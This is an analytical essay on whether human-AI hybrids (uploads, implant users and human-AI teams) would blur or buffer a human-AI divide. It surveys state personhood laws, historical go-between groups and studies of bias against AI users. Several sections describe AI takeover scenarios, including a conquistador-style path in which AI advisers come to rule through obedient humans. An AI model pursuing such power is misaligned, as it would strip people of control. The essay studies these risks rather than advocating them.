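Torres expects that only the very rich would get the chance, because the people who would own the technology already live in gated communities and build private bunkers. Torres is judging the character of some billionaires and says little about costs. Chatbots came from the same companies, yet they spread to hundreds of millions of people within a few years because each additional user costs the company little. Brain surgery does not get cheaper in the same way, so Torres's prediction is more plausible for implants, and perhaps for the first uploads, than for human-AI teams.

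If Torres is right, hybrids will be few enough for everyone else to treat them as an exception or put them on the other side. Torres already puts them on the other side, so on this view they do not blur the line. In the article, Torres sets "Team Human" against "Team Posthuman" and argues that uploads would be a new species, because they could share memories at will until individuals dissolved into a single hive mind.

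Uploads could still become numerous by copying themselves, but a million copies of one woman would share one family. In the human cases, the lines between groups softened partly because many people had relatives on both sides. If a million uploads came from a million families, a large part of the population would have a personal reason to dislike the line between humans and AIs. With a million copies of one person, only a few dozen people would.

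Merging could reduce the number of beings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) criticises Altman and his followers for assuming that a merge would multiply minds. It cites a long line of science fiction in which advanced technology leads people to fuse instead, such as Greg Egan's story "Closer", where two lovers end up as one digital entity. Fiction is poor evidence about the future, but Altman never explained how many members his one team would have, and a few enormous minds beside billions of ordinary people would look much like two sides.

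### One spectrum or three groups

Hybrids may not form a range like that of colour in Brazil, which varies in small steps, often within one family. In the online dialogue about digital humans and merging, mishka asked whether digital humans and merges could reliably be told apart. Helm-Burger thought they could in principle, because a digital human stays within the limits of a biological brain while a merge adds an AI. But one of his examples of a merge was a digital human with a fast connection to an AI, perhaps one that could read and change its neurons directly. So a digital human, like a Neuralink patient, can be half of a human-AI team.

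Hybrids can be ranked from most to least human in different ways, with different results. Three examples are a paralysed man who moves a cursor through an implant, a programmer whose AI agents write nearly all her code, and an uploaded human mind. Ranked by what they are made of, the programmer would be the most human, because her body contains no machine parts, and the upload would be the least. Ranked by how much of the thinking comes from a human mind, the upload and the man with the implant would be at the human end, and the programmer would be nearest to the machines. None of the three is in the middle on both rankings, and a politician could use the first to exclude the upload or the second to exclude the programmer.

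Some of the gaps may close. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes headbands that would turn a wearer's thoughts into text for an AI, without surgery. In one scene, set in 2027, Bashkansky is making coffee and briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate over lunch the next day. The headband passes this on, and her AI decides to update a chart that she might want to show the candidate. She never asked for the update, but it would not have happened without her thought. If such devices work, it will often be hard to say whether a person or an AI made a decision, and the erasure argument depends on this kind of uncertainty. Bashkansky had just joined a company that was trying to build these headbands, and she calls her scenes optimistic.

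Interfaces outside the skull would not bring anyone closer to being an upload. mishka thought that they might advance rapidly, while brain emulation could be too far off to matter for the current race. If so, the only common hybrids for years, perhaps decades, would be living people with better tools. Institutions would get used to classing hybrids as human, and would have little practice with any other kind when the first upload arrived.

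Competition might also eliminate groups in the middle of the range between human and AI. If the AI half of a team gets faster every year and the human half does not, the human will slow the team down, and rivals without humans will win the work. Hybrids would then be a brief stage. Defenders of merging reply that systems made of unlike parts often last. Computers that run AI, for example, still combine ordinary processors with graphics chips, although a single kind of chip would be neater. The comparison is weak because engineers keep improving both kinds of chip. Defenders also suggest that some AIs will want living partners so they can share in what it feels like to have a body. Perhaps they will, but nobody can yet know what such AIs would enjoy. Helm-Burger pointed to a more immediate pressure. The easiest way to make a merged system more powerful is to enlarge the AI, so teams that want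 power will tend to become more machine than human.

### States that want a clear line

Bosnia's constitution turned a mixed population into three official peoples, and several American states are now writing a division between humans and AI into law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have considered or passed laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's lower house approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it had not become law by 21 April, and LegiList's *HB 3546* shows no later action.

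Tennessee's bill became law that month. According to FastDemocracy's summary, the word "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and all machines. The bill's sponsors openly wanted a dividing line. Senator Mark Pody describes it in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) as a line between man-made systems and "God-created life".

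Most of the sponsors' other reasons were practical. The Tennessee statement mentions chatbots that ran for office, companies that appointed AI chief executives, and teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to a chatbot. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, told Public Radio Tulsa (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026) that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. He wanted to stop companies from blaming the software when their self-driving cars hit people. Legislators in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copied their definitions from Utah's law and used a list of eleven kinds of thing, including AI and the weather, that can never be persons.

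Hardly anyone seems to have had hybrids in mind, but the laws could still be used to classify them. Tony Rost complains in his *Regulatory Review* article that none of these laws expires or provides for a scientific review. He accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. An upload would be a much stronger candidate, at least for anyone who thinks a mind depends on what a brain does rather than what it is made of. Since uploads are probably decades away, these laws could be very old by the time a case about one reaches court.

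### An upload in Ohio

An Ohio bill has the most detailed definitions. Its sponsor introduced it in September 2025, and it went to a committee in October, according to FastDemocracy's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Suppose it became law, and Ruth, a retired engineer in Columbus, later arranged for a company to scan her brain when she died and run the emulation on its computers.

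The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning, that produces its outputs by computation. Ruth's upload is software, it can learn, and a computer calculates everything it does. Her lawyer could argue that she is really thinking, not simulating thought, but the bill doesn't define "simulating", and it declares all AI systems nonsentient for every purpose in state law. It defines a person as a natural person or another entity that Ohio law recognises, but excludes AI systems, so on this reading Ruth's upload would not be a person.

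Under the Ohio bill, the upload could not own Ruth's house, marry, or sit on the board of the firm she founded. If it designed a bridge, the fee would go to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, most likely the company whose computers it ran on. That company would have to keep it under control and could have to pay for any harm it caused. Virginia's law of 1662 gave planters a financial interest in classing their own children as slaves. The Ohio bill would give the company a similar interest in keeping Ruth's upload classed as a machine, though its drafters were evidently thinking of chatbots.

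Ruth's son Daniel is easier to classify. He has a brain implant and does all his work through AI agents that act on his passing thoughts. Under the bill, he is a natural person and the agents are AI systems that he uses, however much they do for him. If a passing thought led one of them to ruin a client's accounts, he would normally be responsible as the user who "directed or employed" it. The agents' developer would be liable only for a defect or for negligence. California already has a related rule. According to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant there who used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Such rules separate the human in a team from the AIs, and give the human all of the rights and most of the blame.

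If surgeons replaced Daniel's brain with hardware, one small piece at a time, most of his thinking would eventually be computation. The bill does not specify when he would stop being a natural person, so a judge would have to invent a test. South African judges faced the same problem in 1956, when one looked at the proportion of a man's ancestry and another asked how his community regarded him. Daniel's neighbours would probably go on treating him as the same person.

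Tennessee's law is much shorter and would treat Ruth's upload the same way, because the upload is a software program. An earlier draft defined a natural person as a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*, but the state senate replaced that text in April 2026, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. The final version excludes certain things from personhood without defining what makes Daniel a person.

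### Talking to a grandson

Other laws distinguish humans from AIs as speakers rather than as owners. In October 2026 New York's governor signed a law on what chatbots may say to children. Khaleej Times' *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not lead a minor to believe that it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A policy analyst quoted there warns that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined. From the same day, Colorado will require any chatbot to tell minors that it is not human, according to EIN Presswire's *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill*.

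These rules make sense for a company that sells AI girlfriends to fourteen-year-olds, but they would be strange for Ruth's upload. If a court counted the upload as a companion chatbot, and it told a grandson in New York that it missed him, the state could sue the company that runs it. The company's safest course would be to make the upload tell the boy that it is not human and does not really miss him.

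Software can now open accounts by the thousand, which gives websites another reason to sort humans from AIs. Altman also co-founded Tools for Humanity, which runs a project once called Worldcoin that photographs people's irises to check that each account belongs to a different living human. Two Tools for Humanity executives co-founded Merge Labs, so some of the people who want to merge humans with AI are also building one of the best-known tools for telling them apart. Daniel would pass the check and could then let his agents use the account. An upload has no irises, so it couldn't pass, but if Ruth had enrolled while alive, her upload might still have a working account.

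A legislature could make a more generous rule and let an upload inherit the vote and the rights of the person it came from. All the copies of that person would share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by duplicating himself. Ruth's upload would then count as human. This would shift the line, as France did in 1792 when it gave all free men equal rights whatever their colour, but it would not blur it. Someone would still have to decide whether a given program was an emulation of Ruth or a chatbot trained on her letters. Her heirs and the company would probably hire rival experts, since the answer might determine who gets her house.

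### Whose side an upload would take

Even if none of these obstacles mattered, and uploads were common and had full rights, they might not bring peace, because faithful copies of humans would have human faults. Humans have always competed for power and wealth, and police forces and locks exist because people don't automatically look after each other's interests. An uploaded tyrant would still be a tyrant, and would also have backups. Uploads would compete with one another too, and one that learned to improve itself faster than the rest could dominate both them and the people who still had bodies. On this view, uploads would each take whichever side suited them, rather than forming a third party with an interest in keeping the peace.

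This objection is right about motives, since scanning would not make anyone kinder, but it leaves out attachments. Unlike an AI system trained last year, an upload of Ruth would remember her childhood and her marriage, and would presumably still love her son. These ties would give many uploads a reason to oppose a war against humans, even when they stood to gain from it.

Family ties did not prevent conflict in Saint-Domingue, though. Many free people of colour had white fathers and cousins, but they still took up arms against white planters who would not grant them equal rights. Ruth's upload might have a similar grievance against Ohio if a law made it a company's equipment, because it would remember voting there.

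The ties could also weaken over time. A computer might run an upload much faster than a biological brain. At a hundred times the speed, a year for Daniel would be a century for his mother's upload, and his weekly phone calls would reach it about once every two years of its own time. It could slow itself down to stay close to him, but it would then lose work to faster uploads. Helm-Burger warns that an upload under pressure to earn might also adjust itself to enjoy work a little more and care about other things a little less. Each adjustment would make the next easier to accept, and after enough of them the upload might care too little about Daniel to notice that he had stopped calling.

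Human-AI teams are different because their members can separate. Bashkansky could take off her headband and go home to people who have never worn one. mishka thought that a person in such a team should always be able to disconnect, take a long break and reconnect later. That right would protect people's ties to other humans and make it easier for everyone else to tell the person from the AI.

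## Would hybrid groups become buffers that both sides attack?

If hybrid groups do not erase the distinction between humans and AIs, they may end up caught between the two, and their position would then depend on which side is stronger. In October 2026 humans own AI systems, and a company can sell, retrain or delete the ones it has built. Stories about a war with the machines usually start from the opposite situation, in which AI systems have taken over and give the orders.

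### Foreman or tax collector

While humans rule, Daniel, the man with the brain implant and the AI agents, is a kind of foreman. His patron is the firm that employs him, and AI systems work under him. Nobody has shown that AI systems feel anger towards the people who direct them, so anger at Daniel would more likely come from other humans, such as colleagues who cannot match his prices. Californian grocery workers made much the same complaint about Japanese shops.

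After a takeover, he would be much closer to a colonial go-between. He might explain the AIs' decisions to his neighbours, collect what they owed and report anyone who had cut a power cable. The AIs would be his patrons, and his neighbours would have good reason to hate him.

Ruth's upload would change in rank more. Under the Ohio bill it would be a company's equipment, so while humans rule, it would be among the ruled, along with the AI systems on the same machines. After an AI takeover, it might rise to a position of trust because it remembers how humans think and runs on the same hardware as the AIs.

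The transition from human to AI control would itself be dangerous. For a foreman who had worked for human owners, a takeover would resemble decolonisation, because his employers would lose power to the AIs he had supervised. The AIs might see him as a servant of the old rulers, as Indonesian nationalists saw Indo-European clerks in 1945. If he then worked for the AIs, other humans could call him a collaborator, so both sides could turn on him in succession without any agreement between them.

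### An argument in six steps

Sociologists devised the status-gap account for landlords, traders and peasants. Applied to hybrids, it becomes a six-step argument. This version is a reconstruction and does not come from any one writer on AI.

1. Direct dealings between humans and AIs are difficult or costly.
2. Hybrids therefore do much of the visible work between them.
3. Hybrids depend on the stronger side for protection, income or the means of staying alive.
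4. The stronger side later leaves, or stops needing them.
5. Others can still tell who the hybrids are.
6. So both sides may turn on them.

The timing also matters. If the stronger side stopped needing go-betweens within a year, hybrids would hardly have had time to make enemies.

An argument with this many steps is also weaker than it sounds. If each of the first five steps has a 70 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about 17 percent. The 70 percent figure is invented, and some steps are much more likely than others.

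### Conquerors who needed interpreters

The best evidence that a new ruler needs go-betweens comes from small forces that conquered large populations. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. For his final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and later ruled through puppets. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about 1,000 Portuguese soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, again with local allies.

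Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, wanted to show that a small AI could take over much of the world without godlike weapons. It might only need to be somewhat better than its rivals at technology, strategy and diplomacy. He says he is not a historian and that these cases prove nothing about AI.

Cortés needed interpreters to talk to the people he was trying to win over. At first he spoke Spanish to Gerónimo de Aguilar, a shipwrecked Spaniard who had learned Maya. Aguilar translated his words into Maya for Malinche, an enslaved woman, who translated them into Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Malinche soon learned Spanish and interpreted alone, and she had a son with Cortés. Centuries later, Mexican nationalists turned her name into a word for preferring foreigners to one's own people.

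Spanish rule still relied on local people after the fighting. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo called military takeover a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. A reader added in the discussion that the Spanish worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

Kokotajlo's essay sketches an AI version of this, in which humans with AI advisers fight other humans and win. By the end, the advisers are the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. The obedient humans would be human-AI teams doing the work most likely to make other people hate them.

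Historians have objected to conquest stories of this kind, and readers raised some of the same objections with Kokotajlo. Matthew Restall argues that the conquistadors exaggerated their part in the victories and how complete they were. Many native states had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and large areas stayed outside Spanish control for generations. J. C. Sharman argues that before about 1800 Europeans in Asia and Africa survived mostly by deferring to stronger local rulers. In his view, the Portuguese held some ports at the edges of other people's empires. Other readers thought Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories.

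If the historians are right, the Spanish needed local help even more than Kokotajlo first suggested. But the helpers look less like a buffer, because they had their own armies and aims. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. This happened to many allies, but the people of Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, kept a favoured status under Spanish rule, including their own local government. An ally that could have changed sides had more bargaining power than a clerk.

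Afonso's case suggests the opposite. The Portuguese planned to cut out the merchants who had handled the trade between the Indian Ocean and Europe. Portuguese ships could make the whole journey, so the Portuguese treated these middlemen as competitors.

### Rulers who can copy their clerks

An AI ruler might also be able to govern without intermediaries. British officials in India each had to learn a language and a district. If a thousand officials each need a year of study, the government pays for a thousand years of study, and pays again to train their replacements when they retire. An AI system could learn the job once, and its copies would already know most of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes the general point that human expertise takes years to train and can't be copied directly, while making another copy of an AI takes only computing power. Since AI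 systems already speak the major human languages, they might need the kind of help that Malinche gave Cortés only briefly, or never.

Legislators who want to keep humans and machines apart may create work for go-betweens. Under a law like Tennessee's, an AI system is not a person, so if it needed to rent a building, it would probably need someone like Daniel to sign the lease. That work would last only as long as human law did, since AIs that had taken over could repeal such laws.

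An AI ruler would also need humans to enforce its rule until machines could patrol streets and arrest people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police and armies, and that these people can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could automate much of this work too, which would make governments more powerful and protest less effective.

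Even where a go-between is necessary, it doesn't have to be a hybrid. Kulveit and colleagues imagine people needing AI's help to take part in some areas of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. An ordinary AI assistant could explain a new tax to a farmer, and the farmer could take out his anger on the assistant. If the ruler wanted someone else to take the blame, it could build a program to do that more easily than it could recruit Daniel.

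### When the work runs out

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about what happens to people when institutions no longer need them. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for more than a century. Most governments rely heavily on their citizens for taxes, and all of them rely on people to run offices and carry weapons. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why economies and states serve people. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, a government would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, even if no AI plotted against anyone.

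Hybrids might keep their jobs longer than other people, since a person working closely with an AI can do things that neither can do alone. But high pay would be a poor sign of security, because Daniel could be earning more than ever a year before his employer stopped needing him. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which AI takes over every human task within a fixed period. Wages rise at first, presumably because the remaining human work becomes a bottleneck, and then collapse before the last task is automated.

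Institutions also treat people decently for reasons other than depending on them, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that can ignore their citizens because they live on oil money. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners have mostly stopped working, yet politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners belong to a society whose younger members still work and serve in the army, and that no state has yet had to manage without both its citizens' work and their military service.

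It also matters whether the patron leaves or just loses interest. The British had a country to go back to, and when they left India, Anglo-Indians lost much of their advantage at work. AI rulers would have no such country and would probably leave only if humans defeated them. If they stayed, they could go on protecting hybrids they no longer needed, perhaps using few of their resources. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people keep considerable wealth but lose their influence over the economy. Hybrids in that position would no longer work as brokers but could live on their savings, and it is hard to see who would gain much by attacking them.

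### A brain on credit

An upload would depend on a patron more completely than the other two kinds of hybrid, because its mind is active only while someone runs it. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the economics of this unusually early, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumes that uploads arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely, but much of his reasoning does not depend on the order.

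In one of his examples, an uploaded contract lawyer lets somebody pay for a copy of her. The copy can borrow the price of a new computer brain and body and repay the loan out of its wages, but it faces eviction from that brain if it runs out of money. As long as copies can earn more than they need, she and others like her have a reason to make more of them. Wages fall close to the lowest that any competent upload lawyer will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their work, and copies of one woman make up a large share of the profession.

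A family of copied lawyers would be even more concentrated in one occupation than the Chinese of Cambodia were, and would anger the people it had displaced. Hanson expects this kind of trouble, noting that voters already react strongly to competition from foreign workers. He thinks they might react far more strongly to "machine-people" with strange values, and might ban uploading or ban only copying.

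Unlike the Jewish lenders of the Pale of Settlement, the uploads Hanson imagines would owe money to the majority. Ordinary people could own shares in the firms that lend to the uploads, so they would grow richer as the uploads worked and lose money if a mob destroyed them. Sharing gains helped to protect the Muslim merchants Jha studied, and this would be one way to do it. It would not work for people who owned no shares, and Hanson admits that people may fail to diversify their investments and later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

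Hanson also asks whether uploads might seize power and refuse to repay their loans. He compares them with short people, who could in theory kill all the tall people tonight but do not, because some of their best friends are tall and because they cannot know which group would be next. He argues that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advises letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else. He also warns against heavy special taxes and against treating uploads as property, and the Ohio bill could do the latter.

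Integration has not always kept groups safe. German Jews were well integrated by 1933 and often married Christians, and mixed families did not prevent the war in Bosnia. Short people are an easy case because they have never collected taxes for a foreign ruler or dominated the legal profession. Hanson's advice may still be good, since separation would probably make things worse.

His forecast also casts doubt on whether uploads would stay in the middle. He thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs. Such a group might depend on lenders at first but later be strong enough to ignore them, and the uploads would then be one of the two sides.

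Augmented people depend on a more ordinary kind of patron, the company that maintains their device, and a few have already lost theirs. The American company Second Sight sold retinal implants that gave some blind people a limited form of vision. It stopped making them in 2019 and nearly closed in 2020, and roughly 350 users could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. Nobody attacked them, but some were left with implants that no longer worked.

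Members of human-AI teams are in a better position, at least while several companies sell similar systems. If one supplier raised its prices or shut down, Daniel could move his work to another. After a takeover by a single group of AIs, he might have no other supplier.

### What people now think of AI users

A hybrid can serve as a buffer only if people notice it and react to it as a hybrid. Some evidence of such reactions comes from four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025). The experiments found that people who use AI at work expect others to think less of their competence and motivation, and that others do.

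*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by the same three researchers, compared employees who used AI with those who had help from another source or no help. Observers rated the AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* adds that the penalty for using AI was also harsher than for using other software, which suggests that people object to something about AI in particular.

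*The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports another experiment, in which reviewers judged identical computer code. They rated an engineer's competence 9 percent lower on average when they believed the engineer had used AI to write it. Ratings fell more for women and older workers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* cites research suggesting that people who hand tasks to AI can also seem less authentic, less caring and less moral.

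These penalties may shrink as AI becomes ordinary. Wang (2026) argues in *Inspired or entitled?* that people now learn less about a colleague from knowing that they use AI, and look at the results instead. Wang ran an experiment with 240 full-time employees and a field study of 360 pairs of employees and supervisors. When people's tasks depended on each other, a colleague's good AI-assisted work was linked to people asking for advice more often and then performing better. When their tasks were separate, it was linked to people feeling they deserved the same rewards and then performing worse.

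### What AI systems choose

On the AI side, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested in *AI–AI bias* whether language models favour things that other language models describe. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they had one text by a human and others by five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model then chose between a human text and an AI text, seeing every pair in both orders.

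When GPT-4 wrote the AI text, the models chose the AI-described product 89 percent of the time, while human raters chose it 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 percent for models and 61 percent for humans) and films (70 and 58 percent). The gap disappeared for film summaries written by GPT-3.5. The human comparison is weak because it used 13 research assistants, with only six for each kind of item.

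The models were not told who had written what, so their preference would help anyone who let an AI write for them, however the models recognised the AI's writing. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good AI system to avoid discrimination by other AI systems. On this evidence, Daniel's agents would help him when he deals with AI systems, but his colleagues would respect him somewhat less.

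If each model favoured its own writing, the AI side might divide into camps, and a team built on one company's model might do badly with another's. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested for this in the same data, using 21,828 valid choices. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than the general pattern predicted, which could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The data would probably have revealed a preference of 5 points, but not one much below 3. Models still preferred AI-written text in general. The order of the two texts also had a strong effect, deciding the choice for a median of 40 percent of items in the runs where the records allow a check.

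None of these studies measured hostility to hybrids in a conflict. Thinking a colleague lazy is much milder than attacking him, and choosing a film by its summary doesn't show loyalty to whoever wrote the summary. The models that Laurito and colleagues tested are also several generations old as of late 2026. But the results do show that both people and AI systems can treat someone differently because of AI help, even without a conflict.

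### Who could still tell

The penalty for using AI at work leads some employees to hide their use, according to the Fuqua School of Business. This is something like passing as European, but easier, because they don't have to cut ties with their relatives. If an AI government fell, a mob would find it hard to identify everyone who had worked closely with AI, especially if nearly everyone had used it a little.

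An AI patron would find it easier to identify the members of a hybrid group than colonial officials in India found it to identify Anglo-Indians, whose number they could not agree on. The company that supplies an AI system can usually keep records of who used it, when and for what, and those records could survive a change of rulers. If humans captured them, a mob would have a list of people to attack.

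The table compares the three kinds of hybrid on the points that matter most to the argument. Its entries are judgements about technology that mostly does not exist yet.

| | Uploads | Augmented people | Human-AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a patron | Very high: cannot run without a computer, perhaps bought on credit | Moderate: can live without the device but lose what it does | Moderate: need a supplier, but can change it if there are several |
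| Visibility | High to whoever runs the computer, low in a written conversation | Low in the street, high in medical and company records | Low if members keep quiet, high in the supplier's records |
| Ability to leave | Can move to another computer but cannot become biological again | Can usually stop using the device, though removal needs surgery | The human can log off |
| Ease of replacement | Very easy: another copy can do the same work | Harder while few people have the device | Easy once an AI works as well alone |

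On these points uploads fit the buffer argument best and teams fit it worst. A team can dissolve before a crowd attacks if its human members can still earn a living. An upload remains an upload whatever job it does, and its skills give it little protection because an employer that loses one copy can start another. An upload is therefore easier for a patron to abandon than an experienced Indian merchant was.

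Leaving would also be different for an upload. Hanson expects that uploads could travel long distances over ordinary communication lines, so Ruth's upload might reach another country in minutes. But he adds that uploads may be afraid to travel this way without strong cryptography, because a thief who intercepted one copy could make millions more and force them to work as slaves. Her old patron could also keep a copy. Ruth's upload might then be safe abroad while the copy still worked in Ohio, where her neighbours could go on blaming it for whatever its owner told it to do.
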